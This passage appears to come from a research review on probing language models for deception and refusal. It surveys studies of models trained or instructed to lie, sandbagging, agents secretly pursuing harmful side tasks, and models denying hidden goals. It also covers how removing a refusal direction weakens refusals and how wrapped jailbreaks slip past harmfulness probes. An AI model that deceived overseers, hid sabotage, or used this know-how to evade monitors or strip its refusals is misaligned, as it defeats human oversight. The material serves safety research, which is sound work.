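A liar who denies lying gives the same answer as an honest model, "No", so a probe that reads only the answer token can't tell them apart. If half of the lies end in a confession, such a probe scores the confessions above every honest conversation and the denials the same as the honest conversations, for an AUROC of 0.75. If every liar denies lying, its AUROC is 0.5.

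Cooney and colleagues tested this probe and a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. For the trained models, they used each model's written reasoning to check that it believed the opposite of what it said. For example, one model reasons that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender.

| Probe | Measure | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
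|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged over the reply | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Averaged over the reply | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up answer | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up answer | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |

On the trained models, the two probes rank replies about equally well, but the averaging probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. Much of its failure therefore comes from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary chat replies. The follow-up question gives every conversation the same ending, which may keep the scores on a more comparable scale.

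Cooney and colleagues also tried the question "Were you being honest with that response?" A model that keeps lying answers "Yes" to this question and "No" to the original. Median balanced accuracy on instructed lies was 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the original question. They trained a new probe for each question, so the result does not show that a single probe still works when the meanings of "Yes" and "No" are reversed.

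### The FIBS probes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained follow-up probes on a much larger scale, with 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most of the conversations end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the label records whether the final reply is false:

| First reply | Follow-up answer | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | True |
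| Honest | No | False |
| Deceptive | Yes | False |
| Deceptive | No | True |

This is the exclusive-or pattern from Jayabahu's game. If all four cases are equally common, a probe has to combine the first reply and the follow-up answer, as it does with Bhandari and colleagues' balanced labels.

In testing, Hollinsworth and colleagues write the follow-up answer themselves. They score each conversation once with the answer that would be a lie and once with the truthful one, then subtract the second score from the first. Honest and deceptive conversations therefore end in the same words. The hidden states may still reflect which answer the model would have preferred, so the researchers also measure that preference directly, as the difference in log-probability between admitting and denying.

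The paper compares linear probes with larger ones, including a small transformer called the axial probe, which reads six layers and every token of the last exchange.

**Specific and vague questions.** In two tests, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, an AI agent does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful side task. The most specific question, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", gave the highest AUROC in 29 of 36 combinations of agent and probe on SHADE-Arena and in 11 of 12 on BashArena. The other questions were about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, or anything misaligned with the user's intent. Wording mattered most for small models. On SHADE-Arena, changing the wording changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on the Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.

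A drawback of specific questions is that an overseer has to suspect the right thing to ask them. A specific question may also give the model information that it uses to classify its action, so a higher probe score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had classified the action as deceptive before the question.

**Earlier reasoning.** In another test, a model first gives the same answer to a multiple-choice question all ten times. The prompt then adds a hint that the answer key marks a particular letter as correct. In the deceptive cases, the model switches to that letter without mentioning the key in its visible answer, and a follow-up question asks whether it would have given the same answer without the key. Keeping the model's written reasoning in the conversation raised the AUROC of every probe on the four models tested this way. But the reasoning mentioned the hint in 98–100% of deceptive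 cases and only 60–74% of honest ones, so the probes may have improved by detecting these mentions.

With the sabotaging agents, however, keeping the reasoning lowered every probe's AUROC by 0.13 to 0.17 on the smallest Nemotron-3 model and changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest.

**Fixed thresholds.** For the answer-key test, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that 5% of honest conversations from the training sources would exceed it. The axial probe then caught 53–97% of lies and flagged 0–7% of honest answers on every model except Qwen3.5-2B and Nemotron-3 Nano, which use the fewest parameters per token. On those two models, the axial probe and another of the larger probes flagged 20–97% of honest answers. The linear probes caught at most 42% of lies on any model when the reasoning was removed.

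The thresholds for the sabotage tests came from the test data, so those results don't show whether a threshold carries over from one dataset to another. On AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks examples, the best probes scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976).

The most direct evidence that these probes detect more than words comes from two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

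The two sets come from differently trained models, so the probe could in principle be telling the models apart rather than detecting lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared each model's denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it lacks. The median AUROC over eight models was 0.91, but at a threshold allowing 2% false alarms, the axial probe detected a median of only 40% of the lies.

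The models' own preference for admitting or denying also had a median AUROC of 0.91, so in this test the probe had no clear advantage over checking which answer the model favours. The difference was larger when Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. The probes scored at least 0.98 on Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, while the models' own preference scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across the whole Qwen family.

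### Kinds of lie that were absent from training

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects honest and deceptive replies from six kinds of scenario. Cooney and colleagues report that activation probes and a detector based on answer probabilities both had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings, possibly because researchers had trained the detectors on lies they wrote themselves, which may differ from those a model produces.

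Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models gave the replies themselves, including chess sandbagging, flattery and false accounts of the model's own reasoning. Each detector was a Gemma-3 language model, rather than a classifier of hidden states, fine-tuned to answer "Did you lie?" with A for yes or B for no.

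Training detectors on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half stayed at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Both halves used the same A/B format, so new answer symbols cannot explain the gap, but the conversations differed. Detectors trained on models denying that they could draw with text characters worked fairly well on chess sandbagging, where models also pretend to be incapable. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their categories of lying did.

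Their labels are also uncertain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and some supposed lies may have been honest confusion, so a detector that disagrees with such a label is not necessarily wrong.

An even simpler confound, which model wrote the text, can make a deception detector look accurate. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise a text. The classifiers caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They could also separate honest texts by two different models, so they had learned to recognise the writer. These classifiers did not read hidden states, but a probe that does can make the same kind of mistake whenever its honest and deceptive examples come from different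 models, datasets or templates.

### One deception probe or several

These failures may occur because deception is several different things, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. They recommend matching the probe to the threat. They wrote pairs of honest and dishonest instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

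The last figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its performance on the test data. The best of 23 candidates would look better than average even if the differences were partly luck. They also tested probes on synthetic data where they knew the kind of deception beforehand, and the targeted probes often beat the standard one.

But their ten datasets also differ in format, and a specialised probe may suit a dataset for that reason. To show that the kind of deception matters, an experiment has to change it while the format stays the same. Few do:

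| Comparison | Does the format change? | Does the kind of deception change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original sandbagging reply or fixed sentence | Yes | No |
| Different follow-up questions about the same actions (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Earlier reasoning kept or removed (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Only the context | No |
| Ten deception datasets (Natarajan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
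| Half of the lie types held out (Hopkins and colleagues) | In the conversation, not in the detector's answer | Yes |
| Mixed models or a single model (Lin and colleagues) | No | No, only who wrote the text |

*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) compares two kinds of deception in the same format. For each of 97 questions, Berger wrote or selected an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that is not false, each a single sentence. For example, a model asked which industry Broadcom is in might mislead by replying that the company originally made LEDs. A truth probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on plain statements, flagged 83.5% of the false answers but only 53.6% of the misleading ones. Since the format is the same, this gap comes from the kind of deception.

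When Berger trained and tested the probe on short dialogues instead, it flagged 74.2% of the misleading answers, and false alarms on honest answers fell from 22.7% to 7.2%. So part of the apparent difference between kinds of deception was due to the format. However, the probe may have improved by detecting answers that fail to address the question, rather than by detecting deception. Some of the misleading answers have this flaw, which is visible only in a dialogue.

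A limited probe can also make deception look more varied than it is. On the trained liars from the study by Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94 with no follow-up question, compared with 0.75 for the original "Did you lie?" probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a separate axial probe for each model, always on the same broad data. Their linear probes, trained on the same data, reached medians of only 0.74 to 0.86 in the deeper layers, so much of the axial probe's gain came from reading more layers and tokens. This partly weakens the case for several probes, since a single training procedure worked on most of these models. It also means that a linear probe's failure on a new kind of lie is poor evidence that the model represents that lie differently.

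## Refusal when the model must reply with a letter

Changing the format in the deception tests still left the model free to lie or be honest, but changing it in a refusal test can remove the option to refuse. A model that would decline a dangerous question in its own words has no obvious way to decline if it may write only A, B, C or D. A low reading from a refusal probe may then mean either that the probe failed or that the model isn't refusing.

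### The refusal direction

The standard way to measure refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed a direction r by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding r to the hidden states made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing r made the models refuse fewer harmful requests.

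The yoga reply also shows why it is hard to say what r represents. The model gave danger as its reason, so the direction may have made yoga look harmful instead of triggering a refusal directly. Harm and refusal coincide in nearly all the examples, so r could reflect harm, the decision to refuse or the usual first words of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and later work finds a separate direction for harmfulness.

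### Dangerous questions with and without options

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, measured this direction in two formats, using the 3,668 questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question twice, once with its four options and an instruction to output only a letter, and once as an open question without options. They reworded 830 questions that depended on the options.

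Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies (ten sampled per question), and Qwen in 1.3% (eight per question). In the multiple-choice format, both models almost always gave a letter, even for questions they had refused in the open-ended format. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the refusals.

The two formats need different scoring methods, which can themselves create differences in the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions moved scores on several benchmarks by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Gringras attributes this to measurement, because a language model graded the open replies and a simple extraction rule graded the letters. Scoring is less likely to explain the missing refusals in WMDP, because no sensible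 rule would count a reply of "B" as a refusal.

The instruction to reply with only a letter stops the refusals, not the presence of options. Epifantsev and colleagues took 154 questions that Llama usually refused when asked as open questions but answered correctly with a letter, and varied the prompt around them. With the question and options alone, the probability that the reply would begin with "I", as in "I can't help with that", was about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. A sentence that only described the task as multiple choice left the probability of "I" between 0.34 and 0.52. The result was the same for three wordings of the instruction, whether it was in the system prompt or the user's message. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because the dangerous content is identical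 and only the required reply changes.

The study's "refusal signal" is the probability that a reply opens with a word typical of refusals. This works well for Llama, which began 99.5% of its open refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen, the researchers counted both "I" and "As", which began 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other replies. But Qwen refuses so rarely that, by these figures, about 40% of its replies with such an opening were not refusals, compared with about 13% of Llama's.

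### Following the letter and the refusal through the layers

To see when each word becomes likely, Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The older logit lens, which reads an earlier hidden state as though it were the last one, can fail badly, because different layers may represent the same thing differently. In two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the logit lens often predicted the token the model had just read. The tuned lens first translates the state into the form the last layer uses:

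tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant list b. Training adjusts them until the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible, which makes the lens a probe for the next word by design. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the right answer, so learning facts that don't affect the model's output wouldn't improve the match.

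| What rises | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter, multiple choice | Layers 15–18 | Layers 22–25 |
| Refusal opening, open question | Layers 11–25 | Layers 16–35 |

The letter's probability jumps within a few layers, in the same way for questions the model usually refuses and questions it never refuses. On open questions, the refusal opening gains probability gradually, and gains more on questions the model usually refuses. In the multiple-choice format, the refusal opening's probability stays near zero at every layer. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that the model commits to a letter quickly and that this suppresses the slower build-up of refusal.

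The flat refusal line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper uses one lens trained on open prompts and another trained on multiple-choice prompts. The model almost never outputs "I" after a multiple-choice prompt, so the second lens can match the model's output by giving "I" a probability near zero at every layer, whatever the hidden state contains. Applying the open-prompt lens to the multiple-choice prompts without retraining it would be a fairer test of whether a refusal begins to form.

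The jump also need not mark the point where the format rules out a refusal. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four older models as they answered questions with fixed options. The permitted replies usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half. The researchers also copied hidden states from a task with the replies "positive" and "negative" into runs on questions with the replies A to D. The model still gave a letter when they copied an early layer, but replied "positive" or "negative" when they copied a later one. So by about the middle of the network, the hidden state fixes what kind of reply the model will give, before the model has chosen between the options. If Llama-3.1-8B works the same way, the format could exclude a refusal before the model has picked its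 letter.

### The refusal direction before the letter appears

Epifantsev and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from refused and non-refused prompts in BeaverTails. They then measured the cosine between this direction and the hidden state for each WMDP question. A cosine of 1 means that the two point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. These are the values for Llama at layer 11:

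| Prompt | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | 0.34 |
| Usually refused questions, open | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless reference prompts | 0.03 |

Epifantsev and colleagues describe this as a threefold drop, which understates the change because harmless prompts don't score zero. The open questions score 0.08 to 0.09 above the harmless level and the multiple-choice ones only 0.005 to 0.008 above it, so the multiple-choice format removes at least nine-tenths of the difference. However, even the open questions score closer to the harmless prompts than to the harmful ones, perhaps because a direction computed from BeaverTails is poorly suited to technical questions. The order is the same in Qwen, but all the values are close to zero and the refused groups contain only 67 questions, so the researchers treat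 that result as suggestive.

The Llama values come from layer 11 at the token that ends the user's message. This is four tokens before the answer position and before the letter's likelihood jumps at layers 15 to 18, so the probe is unlikely to be reading the coming letter. The refusal reading is already low at this point, which also counts against the idea that choosing a letter suppresses refusal. A simpler explanation is that the instruction affects refusal directly.

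*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that hidden states at this token in Llama-3.1-8B vary mainly along about 10 dimensions, compared with more than 35 at tokens within the text. For OLMo-3, another open model, the figure is 14.7. With 14.7 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace would contain about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of a direction's length by chance. Moderate overlaps between unrelated directions are therefore normal, so small values at this token need careful interpretation.

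Epifantsev and colleagues compare the same questions at the same token, which is safer than interpreting a single value. But any shift that the new format causes could fall partly along the refusal direction by chance. Measuring the drop along random directions, chosen to match how the states vary, would show how large a drop could arise by chance.

### Switching off the heads that write the letter

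Attention in each layer has several heads that bring in information separately. To find the heads that promote the answer letters, Epifantsev and colleagues adapted a method from Wiegreffe and colleagues. They applied the unembedding to each head's output and ranked the heads by how much they add to the logits of A, B, C and D. They then switched off the top ten heads in Llama while it answered multiple-choice versions of questions it usually refused in open-ended form.

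Switching off the answer-letter heads lowered the probability of the correct letter from about 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the probability of "I" from about 0.008 to 0.05. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Epifantsev and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the answer-letter heads suppress refusal.

The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, however, so making the letters less likely makes other tokens more likely. For example, the four letters together might have a probability of 0.98, "I" 0.008 and all other tokens 0.012. If we divide each letter's probability by seven and leave the rest alone, the three figures become 0.14, 0.008 and 0.012, which add up to only 0.16. Dividing by that total to make them add up to 1 again gives the letters 0.875, "I" 0.05 and the other tokens 0.075. The probability of "I"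 has risen about sixfold, as in the experiment, although nothing connected with refusal has changed.

The random heads don't rule this out, because they don't write letters. A better control would check whether "I" gains more than "The", which begins 31% of Llama's open replies that aren't refusals. The answer-letter heads are also in layers 24 to 31, so they can't cause the low cosine at layer 11.

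The effect is not general either. It was much harder to stop Qwen from replying with a letter, and its refusal signal stayed near zero. Epifantsev and colleagues also report as a limitation that refusal did not return under the system prompt that requires a letter.

### When a low reading is correct

If the cosines are sound and activation along the refusal direction really does drop in the multiple-choice format, a low reading from a refusal probe is correct, because the model doesn't refuse. The same reading would be a fault in a probe for harm, because the question is as dangerous as before.

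This differs from the correctness tests of Jang and colleagues, whose formats all had one reply for "correct" and another for "incorrect", so the judgment could stay the same while the symbol changed. The instruction to write only A, B, C or D leaves no reply that means "I decline", so it changes what the model does, not just the symbol it uses. If the probe's reading changes too, the format dependence reflects a change in the decision rather than a defect in the probe.

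A real symbol change would add a fifth option that means "I decline to answer". The table shows what three ideal probes would read, assuming the model chooses this option for questions it refuses when they are asked in open-ended form.

| What the frozen probe reads | Open question | Letters A–D | Letters A–E, where E means "I decline" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What the model does* | *Refuses* | *Answers* | *Refuses with "E"* |
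| Harm in the question | High | High | High |
| The decision to refuse | High | Low | High |
| The opening word "I" | High | Low | Low |

WMDP has no such option, so testing on it can distinguish a probe for harm from a probe for refusal, but not a probe for refusal from one that reads the opening word. Given the layer and token used for the Llama measurement, that probe is probably not reading the opening word, but it could be.

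### A probe that read the opening phrase

In another study, the probe was clearly detecting the opening word of the reply. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, many about events after its training data ended. The model declined to answer 147 and answered 402 incorrectly. These refusals express ignorance rather than concern about harm, and Kazei did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

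A linear probe at the answer position separated upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944 at the last layer. Its accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the best classifier that used only features of the question, so it was using some information about the model. Kazei applied the unembedding to the probe's direction to see which words that direction makes more likely. The top ten were all forms of "as", and the eleventh was "there". Nearly all the refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and "there" was the next most common opening.

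Kazei then steered the model along a version of this direction on 30 questions it had originally answered wrongly:

| Strength, relative to the length of the hidden state | Reply opens like a refusal | Whole reply is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

With the direction applied at full strength, every reply began like a refusal, but most then answered the question. Making the model start with the same opening phrase, without changing its hidden states, produced about the same share of complete refusals, roughly one in three. The direction therefore seems to influence refusal only by determining the first word, whereas a commitment to refuse should govern the rest of the reply too.

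This probe read the last layer, where its accuracy was highest, as expected if it was picking up the next word. Jang and colleagues' Yes/No probes also depended more on the reply in late layers. The finding may not apply to a refusal probe a third of the way through Llama, but applying the unembedding to a probe's direction is a quick check on any late-layer probe.

Reading the opening is enough for some purposes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for preserving a model's refusals when a high temperature setting makes word choice more random. The method generates the first few tokens of the model's most likely reply and compares them with known refusal openings. If they match and the reply continues as a refusal, the user gets that reply. Averaged over seven models, this preserved 98.3% of refusals, compared with 91.9% under ordinary random sampling.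 A faster version uses a probe at the answer position to skip the check in clear cases. For that use, it doesn't matter whether the probe reads a decision or an opening phrase.

The experiment also suggests that many refusals are not settled before the reply begins. Without the check, models gave a coherent answer in at least one of ten random samples for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts they would refuse in their most likely reply, depending on the model.

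### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline because a request is unclear or asks for something they can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

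Most of the directions are computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which makes them more alike, so a cosine of 0.5 does not necessarily show a shared core. If two refusal averages and the harmless average lie at equal distances from a common centre, in mutually perpendicular directions, the two differences have a cosine of exactly 0.5 even though the categories share nothing else.

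The steering results are better evidence that the categories have something in common. In all three models tested, adding almost any of the 11 directions made the model refuse most harmful and harmless requests alike, but the style of the refusal differed. For example, directions from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while those from safety data produced warnings about harm or illegality. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues conclude that all kinds of refusal share a component and that each kind also has components of its own.

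Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found a similar division between refusing harmful requests and refusing because the prompt says to refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction could control safety refusals, but removing it did little to stop instructed ones. Even five directions computed for instructed refusal did not control it reliably. Wang and colleagues derived those five directions from the ends of complete replies and the safety direction from prompts alone, which may explain part of the difference.

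A low reading along a safety-refusal direction is poor evidence that a model will answer, because the model may be about to decline for a reason the direction doesn't cover, such as a missing detail in the question or an instruction to refuse.

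## Telling a judgment of harm from a refusal

The WMDP questions separate harm from refusal by changing the format. Harm and refusal also separate without a format change whenever a model refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such requests to find a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues.

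### Two positions and four kinds of request

A chat model's template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words, such as a marker that closes the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues read the hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, the answer position. Both positions can draw on the entire request. When the researchers removed the template tokens after the instruction, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal often forms on those tokens.

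Since harm and refusal coincide in most ordinary requests, the informative cases are the harmful requests that the model accepts and the harmless ones that it refuses:

| Request | Model's behaviour | If states group by harm, it lies near | If states group by behaviour, it lies near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Accepts | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless | Refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

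To place a request, the researchers first average the hidden states of the refused harmful requests (c₁) and of the accepted harmless ones (c₂). They then compare the new state h with both averages, for example by

s = cos(h, c₁) − cos(h, c₂)

A positive s means that the request lies closer to the refused harmful group.

Zhao and colleagues found that the hidden states grouped by harm at the last token of the instruction and by behaviour at the last token of the prompt. Harmful requests that the model accepted lay near refused harmful requests at the first position, but near accepted harmless requests at the second. They also tested neighbouring tokens, but only at the last token of the instruction were accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests both closer to requests with the same harm label in every model.

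Each half of this result has another possible explanation. The states at the end of the instruction might group by wording, since harmful requests tend to share a vocabulary whether or not the model accepts them. The refused harmless requests are some evidence against this, because harmless requests that get refused usually sound dangerous, yet their states still fell on the harmless side.

A model may accept a harmful request because it has come to consider the request harmless. The states at the end of the prompt might then still group by harm, but according to the model's mistaken judgment of it. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection, and the grouping alone can't rule it out.

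Researchers also have to collect the mishandled requests separately for each model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models and measured how often each one complied with about 3,200 harmful requests wrapped in text meant to prevent a refusal. Compliance rates correlated at 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run and at only 0.811 between models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds. One model may therefore comply with harmful requests that a near-identical model refuses.

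### The reply inversion task

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions. The harmfulness direction, taken at the last token of the instruction, is the average state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. The refusal direction is taken at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions is only about 0.1.

Steering with either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so, as with the yoga reply, ordinary steering cannot show whether a direction makes a request look dangerous or directly triggers a refusal.

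The reply inversion task separates these possibilities by changing what the model must say. The prompt states that the user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging the request harmful now calls for a word that usually opens a compliant reply, and judging it harmless calls for a word of refusal. The two directions therefore predict opposite replies:

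| Direction added | Plain request for a cake recipe | Question about whether the request could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives the recipe | "No" |
| Harmfulness | Refuses | "Certainly" |
| Refusal | Refuses | "No" |

The models' answers mostly matched the predictions in the table. Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left "No" unchanged.

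The harmfulness result is stronger than the refusal result. The same harmfulness direction produced a refusal in one format and an affirmative word in the other, so it must do more than promote a fixed set of words. In the refusal test, the model was going to say "No" anyway, so a direction with no effect would have left that reply unchanged.

In Zhao and colleagues' test on a dangerous request, the unsteered model correctly answers "Certainly", meaning that the request is harmful. Adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", although a direction that made the request seem more harmful should have left it unchanged. Subtracting the harmfulness direction also produces "No", as expected if the model now classifies the request as harmless.

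Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness part of the test on newer models. The harmfulness direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in the first test, but none in a second test that compared it with random directions of the same length. In that second test, it pushed the replies towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes only from Qwen2.5-14B.

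The low cosine in Llama 2 is also hard to interpret, because the two directions come from different tokens. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction read at a later token. When both came from the instruction token, the cosine was 0.977. A high figure was almost inevitable in that case, since the examples used to compute the two directions overlap heavily. But the size of the angle can still depend on where the researcher read the states and which examples were averaged, so the steering results are better evidence that harm and refusal are separate.

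### Saying "No" and declining to answer

In a discussion of Zhao and colleagues' paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader called jamies pointed out that "refusal" had different meanings in the two experiments. It meant a reply with a phrase such as "Sorry" in the ordinary steering test, but the answer "No" in the inversion task. A model that answers "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question rather than refused to answer it. jamies argued that if the refusal direction leads to "No" rather than a declined answer, this may undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal.

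Zhao, the first author, agreed that the figure counts "No" replies and said the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function. On this view, the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting whatever words mean refusal in context. It remains unclear whether models also represent the more abstract idea of declining to answer. Zhao expected that if the prompt no longer asked for "No" or "Certainly", the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

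The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the main finding about harm. The same problem arose with WMDP, and a similar remedy is to permit a third reply, such as "Pass", for declining to answer. On a harmful request, a direction that strengthened the decision to refuse should then favour "Pass", while one that only promoted negative words should favour "No". In Kazei's steering results, most replies began like a refusal and then answered anyway, which makes it plausible that the direction only promotes negative words, although those refusals concerned missing knowledge.

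### When the judgment outlasts the refusal

If the two signals are separate, a monitor could detect harm even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's state at the end of the instruction is closer to its states for harmful requests or for harmless ones. They tested it on jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get past a model's refusal. For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was low but the harm signal was still high. On requests that relied on persuasion, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

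The harm signal also hardly changed after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. This may mean, as they suggest, that the model's belief about harm survives such training. But a probe that read only the wording of a request would be just as stable, because fine-tuning doesn't change the wording.

*HARC* (2026) also finds separate directions for harm and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model begins its reply. It proposes a training method that links the two directions, so that a model that recognises harm is more likely to refuse.

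Representing harmfulness may take more than one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) computes a direction for each of many kinds of harm and finds that these directions lie in a low-dimensional space with one dominant direction. A probe along the dominant direction could work well on average and still miss a kind of harm whose direction has little overlap with it.

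### Requests wrapped in other text

Many harmfulness probes read the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that behaviour matters more than harm. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on harmful requests written plainly and on the same requests embedded in other text, such as a role-play. The probes were trained only on plain requests. The table also gives the probes' false alarms on XSTest's harmless prompts, and results for a method that reads the whole request.

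| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token: plain harmful requests flagged | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Last token: wrapped harmful requests flagged | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Last token: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Whole request: wrapped harmful requests flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Whole request: harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

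Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but it would also raise the false alarm rate, which is already high. Making the probe sixteen times as wide raised detection of wrapped requests to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo, so larger probes were not a reliable solution either.

Doda then applied the same probes, unchanged, to earlier tokens. Doda could locate the original request inside the surrounding text in 279 of the 696 wrapped requests that the probes had missed, and the probes flagged all 279 when applied to the tokens of the original request. Doda concludes that the evidence of harm is present earlier in the prompt, but the probes can no longer detect it by the end.

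That conclusion is plausible, but 279 out of 279 is weaker evidence than it seems. When Doda took the highest score over all the tokens in a prompt, the probes flagged every wrapped request but also every harmless XSTest prompt. On Llama, the harmless prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the last token. A probe fitted at the last token evidently gives high scores to many earlier tokens, harmful or not, so a high score on the harmful words means little without a comparison with scores on equally long harmless passages.

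The whole-request method avoids relying on any single score:

1. Reduce the hidden state at each token to 64 numbers.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model, which describes how a sequence moves between a few unobserved states, to the plain harmful requests. Fit another to the harmless ones.
3. For a new request with T tokens, calculate how much more probable its sequence z is under the harmful model than under the harmless one, averaged over the tokens:

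s(z) = (1/T) [log p_harm(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

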